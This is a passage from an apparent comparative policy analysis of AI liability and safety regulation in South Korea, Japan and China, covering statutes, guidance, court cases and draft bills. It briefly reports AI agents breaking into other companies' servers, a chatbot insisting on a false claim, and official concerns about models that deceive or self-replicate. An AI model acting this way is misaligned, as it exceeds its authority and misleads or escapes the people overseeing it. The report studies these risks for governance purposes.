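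Lawmakers have also proposed changing the burden of proof for cars, after a 12-year-old boy died in Gangneung in 2022 when the car his grandmother was driving suddenly sped up. His family blamed the car's electronics, but a trial court rejected their claim against the manufacturer in May 2025. Victims of an opaque AI model are likely to find it even harder than the family did to prove what went wrong.

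Another Korean disaster shows that the state may also have to pay compensation. Companies sold disinfectants for household humidifiers until 2011, and the chemicals damaged users' lungs and killed more than a thousand people. In 2017 legislators created a relief fund, financed largely by the companies. They also amended the Product Liability Act to allow damages of up to three times the loss when a manufacturer knows of a defect, does nothing about it and causes death or serious injury. In June 2024 the Supreme Court upheld awards against the government because officials had been careless in assessing the chemicals and telling the public about them. Three victims received between 3 million and 5 million won each, or roughly $2,000 to $3,300.

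Those awards were tiny, but the reasoning could matter for AI. If the ministry failed to act on an Article 32 report of a serious danger, victims might bring a similar claim. They would have to show that officials acted unlawfully and that acting properly would have prevented the harm. The state would then be liable for supervising badly, a much narrower responsibility than agreeing in advance to cover the residual loss.

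### Promoting first

*A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) traces Korean AI policy from 2016 and finds a lasting habit of promoting the technology first and regulating it later. In its early plans, the government treated AI as a source of growth and paid little attention to its dangers. Even its 2020 ethical standards aimed at "creating a self-regulatory environment" and were not legally binding. Korea also expressed doubts at international meetings about imposing strict duties on companies before the risks were clear.

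This research predates the Act, so the Act is a test of whether the habit has lasted. An early version of the bill openly stated the principle of allowing AI first and regulating it afterwards. Civil-society groups objected, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the clause in 2023, and the National Assembly removed it. Kim also objected to the principle on commercial grounds, arguing that companies can plan for strict rules, but a rule that arrives after they have invested may wipe out the investment.

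Much of the principle remained even without the clause. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) said it had focused on "promoting rather than regulating" when drafting the decree. In the official translation, the chapter on developing AI and its industry has 17 articles, while only six articles elsewhere place duties on companies. An amendment promulgated two days before the Act took effect added measures to encourage public bodies to use AI. Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on the Act and social security, likewise finds that the Act mixes European and American models and leans towards promoting industry.

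The same ministry promotes AI and supervises it, a conflict of interest also seen in nuclear power. Sangchul Park thinks the ministry chose a broad, European-style law partly to gain authority over a new field, and put promotion and regulation into one bill to win over both industry and activists. He also mentions a more creditable motive, which is that the Korean public tends to blame the government after an accident if it had passed no law against the danger. Park knows the process well but isn't neutral, since he advised the ministry against copying the EU in 2021 and belongs to the presidential council that later asked it to amend the Act.

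Critics want to change the Act in opposite directions. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, praises the measures for industry and calls the regulatory mandates blunt. The Korean edition, *통합적 접근의 명암* (Kim and Omaar, 2025), argues that compute thresholds, labels and high-impact duties create paperwork without making companies more accountable. This is a fair criticism of labels on chatbots that everyone already knows are chatbots. It is less convincing for Article 32, because officials can hardly question a developer's safety work without seeing a record of it.

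Civil-society groups wanted the Act to ban some uses of AI, as the EU does. APC (2025), an international network of digital-rights groups, reports objections to the weak penalties, the lack of remedies for people whom AI harms, and the exemption for national defence and security. The lack of remedies is the most serious problem for ordinary injuries, but the exemption could matter more in a catastrophe because it may remove some of the most dangerous systems from the ministry's oversight.

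The president chairs the council that oversees AI strategy. The council's plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. None of its twelve strategic areas, which include computing infrastructure, talent, defence and regulatory reform, is named after safety. But according to Sangchul Park, the plan requires the ministry to rewrite the Act to protect people affected by AI as well as its users. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports that the ministry has begun an early review with industry, academics and civil society.

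### Promoter and risk manager

The Act has the Korean state both promote AI and manage its risks, but gives far more weight to promotion. Developers look for the dangers and make the first decision about how much risk is acceptable. The minister can challenge that decision, which California's officials cannot do under SB 53, but the fine for violations is far smaller than California's. The Act does not require insurance or create a compensation fund, so victims of a catastrophe would bear the residual loss unless the government chose to help, as it did after the humidifier disinfectant disaster.

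Korea could become a stronger risk manager fairly quickly. The ministry could end the grace period in January 2027 and start checking developers' reports before anyone is hurt, without new powers from the National Assembly. Larger fines, a right to compensation or a fund for victims would need legislation.

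## Why does Japan rely on guidelines and existing tort law?

Japan's AI law, unlike Korea's, contains no fines. Government policy has been to rely on existing legislation and soft law, and to add regulation only for risks that businesses cannot be expected to handle voluntarily. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) restated this policy in its April 2026 *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* and concluded that existing liability rules would play a key role when AI causes harm. If no statute specifies how safe a company's AI must be, a judge hearing an injured person's claim may be the first official to decide.

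The policy goes back to an expert panel's interim report of December 2024. According to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024), the panel thought that excessive regulation could obstruct innovation. The government was also worried about falling behind. A Cabinet Office outline of the AI law (2025) describes Japan as lagging in developing and using AI, and notes that many citizens are anxious about the technology. The outline aims to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

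Japanese courts have decided few AI cases, and the resulting uncertainty about lawsuits is one reason companies hesitate to adopt AI, according to METI's announcement of the guidance. The ministry therefore wanted to make liability more predictable, which is a different aim from using it to make developers as careful as possible.

### What must an injured person prove?

METI wrote the guidance with a study group of lawyers and technologists chaired by Tadashi Otsuka, a law professor at Waseda University. The guidance interprets existing law, creates no new rules and does not bind the courts.

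Most claims would rely on Article 709 of the Civil Code. The claimant must show that the defendant was negligent and that this negligence infringed a legally protected interest, such as health or property, and caused damage. Negligence means failing to avoid harm that the defendant could have foreseen. The required level of care rises with the size of the risk and the importance of what is at stake.

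When several parties cause the same harm together, Article 719 makes each of them liable for all of it. It also covers those who help a wrongdoer, even through carelessness. In 2001 the Supreme Court held a karaoke leasing company liable because it had not checked whether its customer had arranged a copyright licence. A victim of AI misuse could try a similar argument against a developer that carelessly supplied a criminal's tool. However, one member of the study group argued that the leasing company dealt with a particular customer who was quite likely to infringe copyright, whereas developers offer AI to the general public, so their duty would mainly be to make misuse less likely.

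The Product Liability Act does not require negligence. Like its Korean counterpart, and unlike the EU's new directive, it covers only movable goods, so it could apply to a delivery robot but not to a chatbot.

Soft law affects these claims through the test for negligence. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, first published in 2024 and last updated in March 2026, are voluntary. But METI thinks that if a company analysed its risks as they recommend and an unusual danger still emerged, a court could treat the analysis as evidence that the danger was unforeseeable. Reasonable precautions against known risks would also help the company's defence. Whether a company followed the guidelines does not by itself decide the case. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could escape liability by following general advice that missed a danger specific to its product.

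### Does the AI assist a person or replace one?

The guidance divides AI into two categories, depending on how a business uses it.

| | AI that assists a person's judgment | AI that replaces a person's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A lawyer uses AI to help prepare advice | A business lets AI decide without a final human check |
| What a court examines | The person's final decision | How the business built and ran the whole process |
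| The business's main duty | Use the output with normal professional care | Choose a suitable system, monitor it and add safeguards where needed |
| The developer's position | Usually not liable if it explained the system's limits | More is expected of it |

A lawyer who relies on AI for advice owes the client the same care as one who does not. The developer is usually not liable because a human decision comes between its system and the harm. METI cites a 2018 case in which a driver followed a satellite navigation system down a narrow road and trees scratched the car. The Fukushima District Court found that the driver should have judged the road independently, and rejected the claim against the manufacturers.

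The developer can still be liable if it did not explain an important limitation, or if it should have designed the system differently because users could not easily see or control a danger.

For AI that replaces human judgment, METI draws on Supreme Court cases about cash machines. No bank employee examines each withdrawal, so the court has asked whether the bank took care in managing the system as a whole. METI would apply a similar test to AI, but only if there is a good reason to leave people out and the AI is accurate and safe enough. For now, the AI would usually have to do at least as well as a reasonable person doing the same work, though that standard could rise as better systems become common.

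One of the guidance's hypothetical cases involves AI visual inspection, which may fall into this second category. The guidance's general principles can be applied to an invented factory that makes a million bicycle brake levers a year, 1,000 of them defective. Human inspectors would miss 50 of these, while an AI camera system misses 20. One of those 20 later snaps and injures a cyclist.

The court would ask whether the production line was too fast for human inspection, whether the AI was as reliable as careful inspectors, and whether the factory had arranged the process properly, rather than whether somebody should have looked at that particular lever. If the cameras worked badly in dim light, the factory might need better lighting or a person to check doubtful images. If a software update raised the number of missed defects from 20 to 60 and nobody noticed, the factory would probably be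 negligent.

If the factory had done everything properly, the cyclist would probably lose under Article 709. She could still win under the Product Liability Act, because the lever is a defective physical product. Somebody harmed by an equally well-run AI service that involved no physical product could not use that Act, so their compensation would depend on the negligence test.

### Where the study group disagreed

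The members disagreed from the first meeting about how far users should be able to trust very accurate AI. METI's minutes of that meeting, *第１回 AI 利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025), record one argument that constant human rechecking of systems such as image recognition would discourage their use. A related proposal would have let professionals trust such systems unless an error was obvious, and would have protected developers whose AI met a certain standard. Officials replied that many civil-law scholars thought professionals such as lawyers still had to make the final decision themselves.

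The published guidance is mostly consistent with the scholars' position on assistive AI, since adopting an assistive AI system's output does not normally change the user's duty. The second category reflects much of the other side's position where AI can properly replace people.

The minutes of the last meeting, METI's *第４回 AI 利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2026), show that the boundary remained awkward. The Japanese draft's name for the second category was AI whose judgment the user "respects". One objection was that this might suggest a duty to respect the AI's judgment, and other members found the name unclear or odd.

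Members disagreed more substantially about AI that screens prospective tenants. One thought that a letting company that adopts the AI's output should simply be responsible for it. Others answered that the company often cannot tell whether a particular output is biased, so its duty should be to choose the model carefully, collect data on its results and keep a way to intervene. The second view fits existing negligence law better, but it leaves a rejected applicant to investigate how the company selected and monitored its software.

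### AI agents and problems of proof

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are the hardest to fit into the categories. Members broadly accepted the draft's duties to set up and run an agent carefully, but wanted more detail on the risks of agents acting through outside tools. They also discussed a case in which an agent's wrong answer might count as soliciting a transaction. One view was that the business using the agent might be liable even if it had taken every possible care. That would be close to strict liability, whereas Article 709 requires negligence.

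The government is now examining a related problem in contract law. A new panel met at the Digital Agency on 24 November 2026 to discuss who is responsible for contracts that AI agents make, such as an order that exceeds the customer's budget (日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026)). The panel plans to settle its basic principles by the end of the year.

Proof is a problem in both categories. The guidance acknowledges, in a separate section on evidence, that it can be difficult to link a company's negligence to the harm. Japanese courts require a high probability of causation rather than scientific certainty, a standard the Supreme Court applied in a 1975 case about a child injured after a lumbar puncture. But Japan has no equivalent of the broad American discovery process, so a claimant may struggle to obtain the test results and logs needed to establish that probability. The new European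 directive addresses this with presumptions in the victim's favour, which METI could not create by interpreting the law.

### What about a catastrophe?

None of the guidance's seven hypothetical cases involves a catastrophe. They cover delivery routes, legal work, image generation, transaction screening, visual inspection, mobile robots and AI agents. The study group also left out open-source AI and cases in which the developer, the provider and the business user are three separate companies. Many uses of frontier models involve three such companies, and a terrorist might well prefer an open-source model because nobody could switch it off.

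If a terrorist used a chatbot's instructions to release a pathogen, the developer would cite the navigation case and argue that a human decision had caused the deaths. Victims would answer that the developer had foreseen this kind of misuse and should have designed the model to refuse. They might win, since they could not see the danger as the driver in the navigation case could see the road. But even if they won completely, the company could not pay the damages.

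The punitive damages Weil proposes would not be available either. Japanese tort law compensates victims and does not punish wrongdoers, and in 1997 the Supreme Court refused to enforce the punitive part of a California judgment. Japan also has no special liability statute for AI like the one that made TEPCO responsible for the Fukushima disaster.

### A law that asks for cooperation

The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed on 28 May 2025, has been fully in force since 1 September that year. It set up an AI strategy headquarters consisting of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister. Three articles matter most for managing risk:

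- Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy.
- Article 13 tells the government to prepare guidelines consistent with international norms.
- Article 16 lets the government collect information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice.

A company that ignores any of this faces no penalty under the Act. But the Act requires the government to review how the law is working, and resolutions adopted alongside it left room for risk-based regulation.

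The government's power to investigate proved weak in practice. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) describes a paper in which officials admitted, without naming the companies, that some had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16. Article 16 also concentrates on harm that has already happened, which would be far too late for a catastrophe. An expert questioned whether the government could use it to demand information about harm that was only feared (日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026)).

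The AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024 at the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, provides technical expertise and evaluates the safety of models. The Act gives it no power to make companies hand over their models.

### Agile governance

Officials justify their preference for guidelines with a theory they call agile governance. Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer who helped develop it at METI before moving to Kyoto University, argues that detailed rules go out of date too quickly for AI, so the law should set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. A company would study its risks, set its own targets, design safeguards, check how they work and keep revising them. It would also have to explain its choices to outsiders. The AI Guidelines for Business use this method.

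METI's reports on governance from 2020 to 2022 still considered ways to hold companies accountable. These included liability without fault for accidents involving complex systems, supported by insurance, and sanctions strong enough to influence large companies. The reports also considered leniency for companies that helped investigate an accident, similar to American agreements in which prosecutors postpone charges against a cooperative company. Such leniency would address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from investigating dangers.

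Japan adopted the flexible part of this plan first. The Act has no sanctions, and the April guidance leaves negligence as the normal test for software. Companies can therefore choose their own precautions without facing the stronger liability that the plan paired with that freedom. This may work for a bank that must protect its reputation with Japanese customers and regulators, but a foreign developer racing its rivals has less reason to comply.

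Frequent revision also depends on hearing from people outside government, and some Japanese critics doubt that officials allow enough time for this. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, complained that it had less than a week to comment on the draft of the second AI Basic Plan, the government's main statement of AI policy. It had complained similarly about the guideline under the AI law. A working group has also been revising the list of risks in the AI Guidelines for Business, but the officials' papers for all three of its meetings were kept secret (日本時事新聞, *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ*, 2026).

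Members of the government's regulatory reform council want a broader change. *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (Ochiai, Nakamuro and colleagues, 2026) recommends rules based on results instead of detailed specifications, new or stricter rules where the risk justifies them, and stronger enforcement.

### The move towards binding rules

The government revised its first Basic Plan after only about six months, partly because models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had increased the risk of cyberattacks (Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*). On 10 July 2026 the headquarters settled the draft of the second plan. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to review the AI law actively and strengthen the AI Safety Institute so the government could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

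A working group began that review in October. Its officials classified AI by capability and risks by type, and proposed binding law only where a highly capable model poses a risk of cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or unexpected behaviour that seriously disrupts society. Existing laws and guidelines would still deal with everything else. Japan would therefore divide harms between courts and officials much as Shavell's theory suggests.

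On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill (*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026)). The table combines that outline with the working group's from nine days earlier.

| | Law in force | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | No specific duty | Required from providers of high-performance AI |
| Reports | Voluntary | Required after serious harm or when the government asks |
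| Official powers | Investigate and advise | Also recommend and order safety measures |
| Penalties | None | For breaking reporting duties or disobeying an order |
| AI Safety Institute | Evaluates models | Larger role |

The bill would cover foreign companies if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. A company that only built another firm's model into its product would probably have lighter duties. According to Kyodo, as relayed by Sina (2026), providers would also have to make models refuse questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons, and stop them from breaking into other companies' servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

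The companies the working group consulted disagreed about how far regulation should go. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary said that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported government oversight limited to frontier developers. Google opposed duties that apply before release and wanted incident reports mainly for serious damage that had already occurred in Japan. Reporting of that kind would miss many warnings. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, feared that it would carry the burden alone if the law did not apply to foreign rivals.

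Officials describe the proposed penalties as indirect. The government would first recommend a change, then order it, and could seek a penalty only if the company disobeyed the order. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports a maximum fine of ¥100 million, or about $628,000, and up to a year in prison for individuals. The company in the earlier example gained $75 million by skipping its precaution, and it would take about 120 such fines a year to cancel that gain. Managers may fear prison more than the company fears the fine. But if officials never discovered the danger, they would not issue an order, and nobody would be punished under these rules, even after the disaster.

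The government plans to submit the bill in the 2027 parliamentary session. It has not yet set the capability threshold, and the outline does not make clear how the duties would apply to a model still in testing or to an openly published model whose developer nobody can identify. The proposal is consistent with the original policy, which allowed regulation where voluntary action could not be expected. The failed inquiries under Article 16 are good evidence that it cannot be expected from some companies. None of the working group's five proposed items concerns compensation, so the victims of a disaster would still depend on Article 709, the developer's assets and whatever the government chose to pay.

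## How does China's state manage AI risk, and what is left to its courts?

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to clear many AI services with officials before offering them to the public, while Japan is still drafting its first enforceable safety duties for developers. But the Chinese checks are mainly for illegal content, and much of what the state has published about weapons and models escaping human control is only guidance. People harmed by AI have to rely on the Civil Code, and courts have been reluctant to hold chatbot companies liable unless they were at fault.

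The gaps matter because China has its own frontier developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) cites mid-2026 assessments that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

### What must a developer do before release?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023. The measures, available in an unofficial translation from AGORA, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Their stated purposes, as translated by Digital Policy Alert, include promoting the healthy development of generative AI and safeguarding national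 security.

A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must assess its security and file with the CAC. For a large public chatbot, the process usually has four steps:

1. The developer tests its training data and the model's answers against a technical standard.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
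3. Officials review the documents, put questions to the model themselves and can ask for changes.
4. If the provincial office and the national CAC are satisfied, the service joins a public list and the developer can launch it.

Officials call this requirement "filing", but it works much like the licence Altman proposed to the Senate. By March 2025, the list included 346 services.

The February 2024 version of the standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination, leaks of trade secrets, invasions of privacy, unreliable answers in fields such as medicine, and content that threatens state power or national unity. The developer must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. A model that answered 25 of 500 would therefore pass. That margin may be tolerable for insults, but even one good answer about growing a pathogen could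 be unacceptable.

Under the same document, developers should watch for longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no passing score for these.

The measures also do not cover research or models that a company uses only internally. They probably would not apply to an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, although other Chinese laws prohibit hacking.

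The strongest sanction is an order to suspend the service. The company in the earlier example earned $300 million a year from its model, so a three-month suspension would cost it $75 million, as much as it gained each year by skipping its precaution. That loss is far more than the maximum fine for a single violation in California, Korea or Japan's draft bill. But the filing process was not designed to detect this kind of missing precaution.

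### Labels and the Cybersecurity Law

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Some labels are visible to the audience, and others are in the file's metadata, where social media platforms can check for them. Labels help people recognise a fake video of a politician, but they don't stop a model from giving instructions for making a nerve agent.

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives officials a statutory basis for monitoring AI risks but places no specific duty on developers. The same amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million.

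Newer rules deal with particular products. Measures on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The December 2025 draft of those measures would have required a staff member to take over a conversation if a user clearly spoke of suicide. This requirement directly addresses the kind of harm alleged in the American chatbot lawsuits, and it would have applied without anyone having to sue.

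### Official guidance on losing control

China's leaders talk about catastrophic risk. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI needed systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. At the World AI Conference in 2026 he said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly the country must improve its measures against loss of control. The Supreme People's Court quotes both speeches when introducing its guidance on AI lawsuits.

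The fullest official account of these dangers is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee and the national internet emergency centre published in September 2025. It warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also considers whether AI could one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The framework recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and ensuring that people can intervene in an emergency.

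None of this binds developers. The committee writes standards, and the framework creates no offence or right to sue. Officials could make parts of it binding, as they did with labelling, but for now it only recommends that developers keep a shutdown mechanism. Duties to have one are rare elsewhere too. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty instruments from China, the United States, Europe, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

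In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a more detailed Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with the consultancy Concordia AI. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and sets two thresholds for these risks. Crossing a yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and a restricted release, and crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment.

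The laboratory then tested recent models from several countries. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Models have become far more capable since then, so these results are reassuring only about models from 2025. The method is more useful, because a developer that uses it knows in advance which findings should make it stop. But no law requires developers to use it, and a company whose model crossed the company's own red line would face the competitive pressure that weakens self-regulation everywhere.

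### How courts have treated generative AI

Under Article 1165 of China's Civil Code, a person who is at fault for infringing someone else's rights must pay for the damage. Strict liability applies only where a law provides for it, as the code does for defective products and highly dangerous activities.

In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found a generative AI company liable for copyright infringement after its service produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Linklaters calls this China's first judgment on infringement by AI-generated content. The court used the 2023 measures to decide what care the company owed. It criticised the company for having no complaints channel and for failing to warn users about infringement or label the pictures. It awarded 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400.

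The Hangzhou Internet Court later ruled against a platform that let users build and share models for generating pictures of Ultraman. The platform had not created or distributed the pictures itself, but according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court held that it had failed to take reasonable care, and an appeal court agreed. In the Guangzhou case, at least, administrative rules helped the claimant by showing what a careful company would have done.

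They helped the defendant in the best-known Chinese case about a chatbot's false statement. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's information, it acknowledged the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

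The court rejected his claim in December 2025. It held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot make a legal commitment and the company had not used it to make one. The Zhejiang legal newspaper's *全国首例生成式AI"幻觉"引发侵权之诉* (2026) gives the court's four reasons for applying fault and not strict product liability:

- A general chatbot is a service with no specific purpose and no practical quality standard.
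- The information it produces is not usually highly dangerous in the Civil Code's sense.
- The provider cannot adequately foresee or control what the chatbot will write.
- Strict liability might burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The third reason is the most debatable, because Weil treats the same lack of control as grounds for strict liability. The company still chose to release a system it could not fully control, and it knew more about it than Liang did.

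The second reason is also limited, because a working recipe for a pathogen might be highly dangerous in a way that a non-existent campus is not. Article 1236 of the Civil Code imposes strict liability for highly dangerous activities, much like the American rule on abnormally dangerous activities. Victims of a frontier-model disaster could argue that it applies, but the argument would be new, and the court's reasoning about industry would count against them.

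### What counts as enough care?

The Hangzhou court said the provider must strictly screen content that the law prohibits, warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's normal methods to make answers more accurate. It found that the company had taken enough care because it had displayed warnings and used a technique that looks up information before answering. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court also gave weight to the model's completed filing with the state. Liang had not proved any loss either, and the court did not think the answer had really influenced his decision.

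Counting the filing as evidence of care is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but it would be much less reasonable after a catastrophe if officials had mostly tested the model for illegal speech.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, reads the first duty as a duty to achieve a result, so a provider is at fault if its model produces prohibited content, however hard it tried to prevent this. The provider need only make a reasonable effort to ensure accuracy. If courts treated instructions for making a nerve agent as prohibited content, Cheng's reading would bring fault liability close to strict liability for one of the most dangerous things a chatbot can do. Victims would still have to prove that the instructions had made the attack possible.

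A Nanjing lawyer, Li Xiaoliang, did better than Liang, at least in principle. Baidu's search engine had displayed an AI answer saying that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, next to a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. Baidu argued that such errors were unforeseeable and that it should not be held responsible for the limits of a new technology. The courts disagreed and found that Baidu had damaged his reputation. According to *Workers' Daily* in *"AI幻觉"一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026), the cases differed because Baidu had actively assembled and published the false information, so the court expected it to check more carefully.

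But Li received only an apology. He had asked for 150,000 yuan in lost earnings as well as damages for distress. According to *Legal Daily*'s *舆论关注"人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案"* (2026), the court refused to award money because AI was still at an early stage and Baidu had taken steps to correct the problem. If courts deny damages to the first victims of a technology because it is new, companies have little financial reason to take care when they know least about its dangers.

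### The Supreme People's Court chooses fault

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court published *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its first general guidance on such cases. The court confirmed that liability requires fault unless a law clearly provides otherwise. Under the opinions, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, how much harm it could do, and what the company did or could have done to prevent it. Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinions do not create new law but carry significant practical authority with lower courts.

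Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, defends the court's distinction between physical products and information in *规则转译* (2026), an article on how courts are adapting old rules. He argues that product liability suits a self-driving car because it can injure people directly, whereas a chatbot mainly produces information.

| Source of the harm | Who is liable? |
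|---|---|
| A defect in a self-driving car or other physical AI product | The producer or seller, without proof of fault |
| A chatbot's answer | The provider, if it was at fault |
| A medical or financial AI service | The provider, if it was at fault, but with a higher duty of care |
| A user who deliberately prompts a model to violate someone's rights | The user, and also the provider if it ignores the victim's notice |

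AI agents don't fit this division well. An agent that shuts down a hospital's computers has no physical body, but it can kill patients more directly than most chatbots can. If judges looked only at whether the AI was built into a machine, a carmaker would be strictly liable for one crash, while the agent's developer could avoid paying for a hundred deaths by showing reasonable care.

The opinions do make some claims easier to prove. If a company refuses without good reason to hand over records it controls, the court can presume that what the claimant says about them is true. A provider may also be liable without receiving a notice. The court's adjudication committee said judges could apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes an online provider share liability if it knew or should have known about a user's wrongdoing and did nothing. *People's Court Daily*'s *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026) reports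 the committee's view that companies cannot take the profits without the responsibility. A developer that ignored obvious signs that a customer was planning an attack could face a claim under Article 1197.

Courts can sometimes act before harm is done. The opinions apply an existing kind of injunction against violations of "personality rights" to AI, and CADE's *China's Supreme People's Court issues AI-generated content guidelines* discusses its use against irreversible harm. Deepfakes are the obvious target, but personality rights under the Civil Code also include life and health, so somebody might in theory seek an order against a dangerous model. They would need evidence that a violation was under way or about to happen, which an outsider would rarely have.

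A court may excuse open-source developers who provide code modules free of charge and openly explain the modules' functions and risks, according to *People's Court Daily*'s *以人为本智能向善* (2026). This protects a volunteer who shares useful software, but it would matter far more if it covered frontier model weights, which several leading Chinese developers publish. The exemption appears among the rules on intellectual property, so judges may not extend it to deaths and injuries. Elsewhere under the opinions, judges should consider how open and closed models differ in how their risks spread and how far those risks can be controlled.

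### Should liability spare a young industry?

*People's Daily* (2026) reported that the Supreme People's Court did not want to burden AI companies so heavily at an early stage that they lost their enthusiasm for innovation. Xiao Wan, who heads a division of the Hangzhou Internet Court, made the same argument after Liang's case and added that a fault rule lets judges raise the standard of care as the technology improves. Courts would set fewer such standards under strict liability, because they would not need to decide what care was reasonable.

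This argument and Ramakrishnan's similar objection to strict liability are stronger for everyday mistakes, such as wrong answers about universities, than for catastrophes, because a disaster could damage the industry more than any lawsuit.

In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* (2026), Zhu Xiaofeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, proposes a compromise for AI-generated false personal information. A company that processes personal data would have to prove it was not at fault, while claimants in other cases would still have to prove fault. This would have suited Li's case, because Baidu knew how its system had produced the answer and Li did not. The same reasoning supports presuming fault whenever only the developer can explain what its model did, although Zhu does not propose this.

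### Two drafts of a national AI law

Chinese scholars have drafted their own AI laws, partly to influence the government's. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led a team that published a model law in 2023 and has revised it several times. Its central idea is a "negative list" of AI that could do serious harm to national security, the public interest, the economy or people's rights. A national AI agency would draw up the list, and anyone who wanted to develop or provide AI on the list would need a licence. For other AI, a developer would only have to file information.

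Zhou's licence matters for catastrophic risk because it would cover development, so it could apply before a company trained the model. The 2023 measures apply when a service reaches the public. Most developers would not need advance approval under Zhou's proposal. The licence requirement would depend on what officials put on the list, and they could easily leave off a danger that nobody had yet noticed.

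Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led another group, which published its draft in March 2024. The draft singles out "critical AI", which includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI that seriously affects people's rights, and foundation models above a certain size or level of use. Developers would register these systems, assess their risks and report safety incidents. This approach is closer to the European one than Zhou's licence is. It would be less likely than the licence to delay useful models, but a developer could train a dangerous model without first persuading an official that it was safe.

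Neither draft would make AI developers strictly liable in every case. Zhou's model law also exempts free, open-source code modules, and the Supreme People's Court has since adopted a very similar exemption. The licence meant to control the most dangerous AI, however, still needs legislation.

China has been slow to pass a dedicated AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its yearly legislative plans in 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a general promise to work on laws for AI's healthy development. The current five-year plan calls for better AI laws and for rules on the responsibilities of developers, operators and users. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called for faster work on the AI law. The Supreme People's Court confirmed in September 2026 that China still did not have one.

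Parliament is moving faster on cars, and a revision of the traffic law had its first reading in August 2026. *National Business Daily* (2026) reports that it would hold manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic offences committed while a car was driving itself. Legislators can more easily agree on who is responsible when a car runs a red light than when a general-purpose model causes harm.

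### Who can challenge the regulator?

A company can ask a court to review a particular decision, such as a fine or a refusal to accept its filing, but it cannot sue to strike down a general rule. Judges reviewing a decision can examine some of the lower-level policy documents behind it, but not ministerial rules such as the 2023 measures. To have a central agency's decision reconsidered without going to court, a company must normally ask the same agency. The Data Security Law makes decisions in national security reviews of data final.

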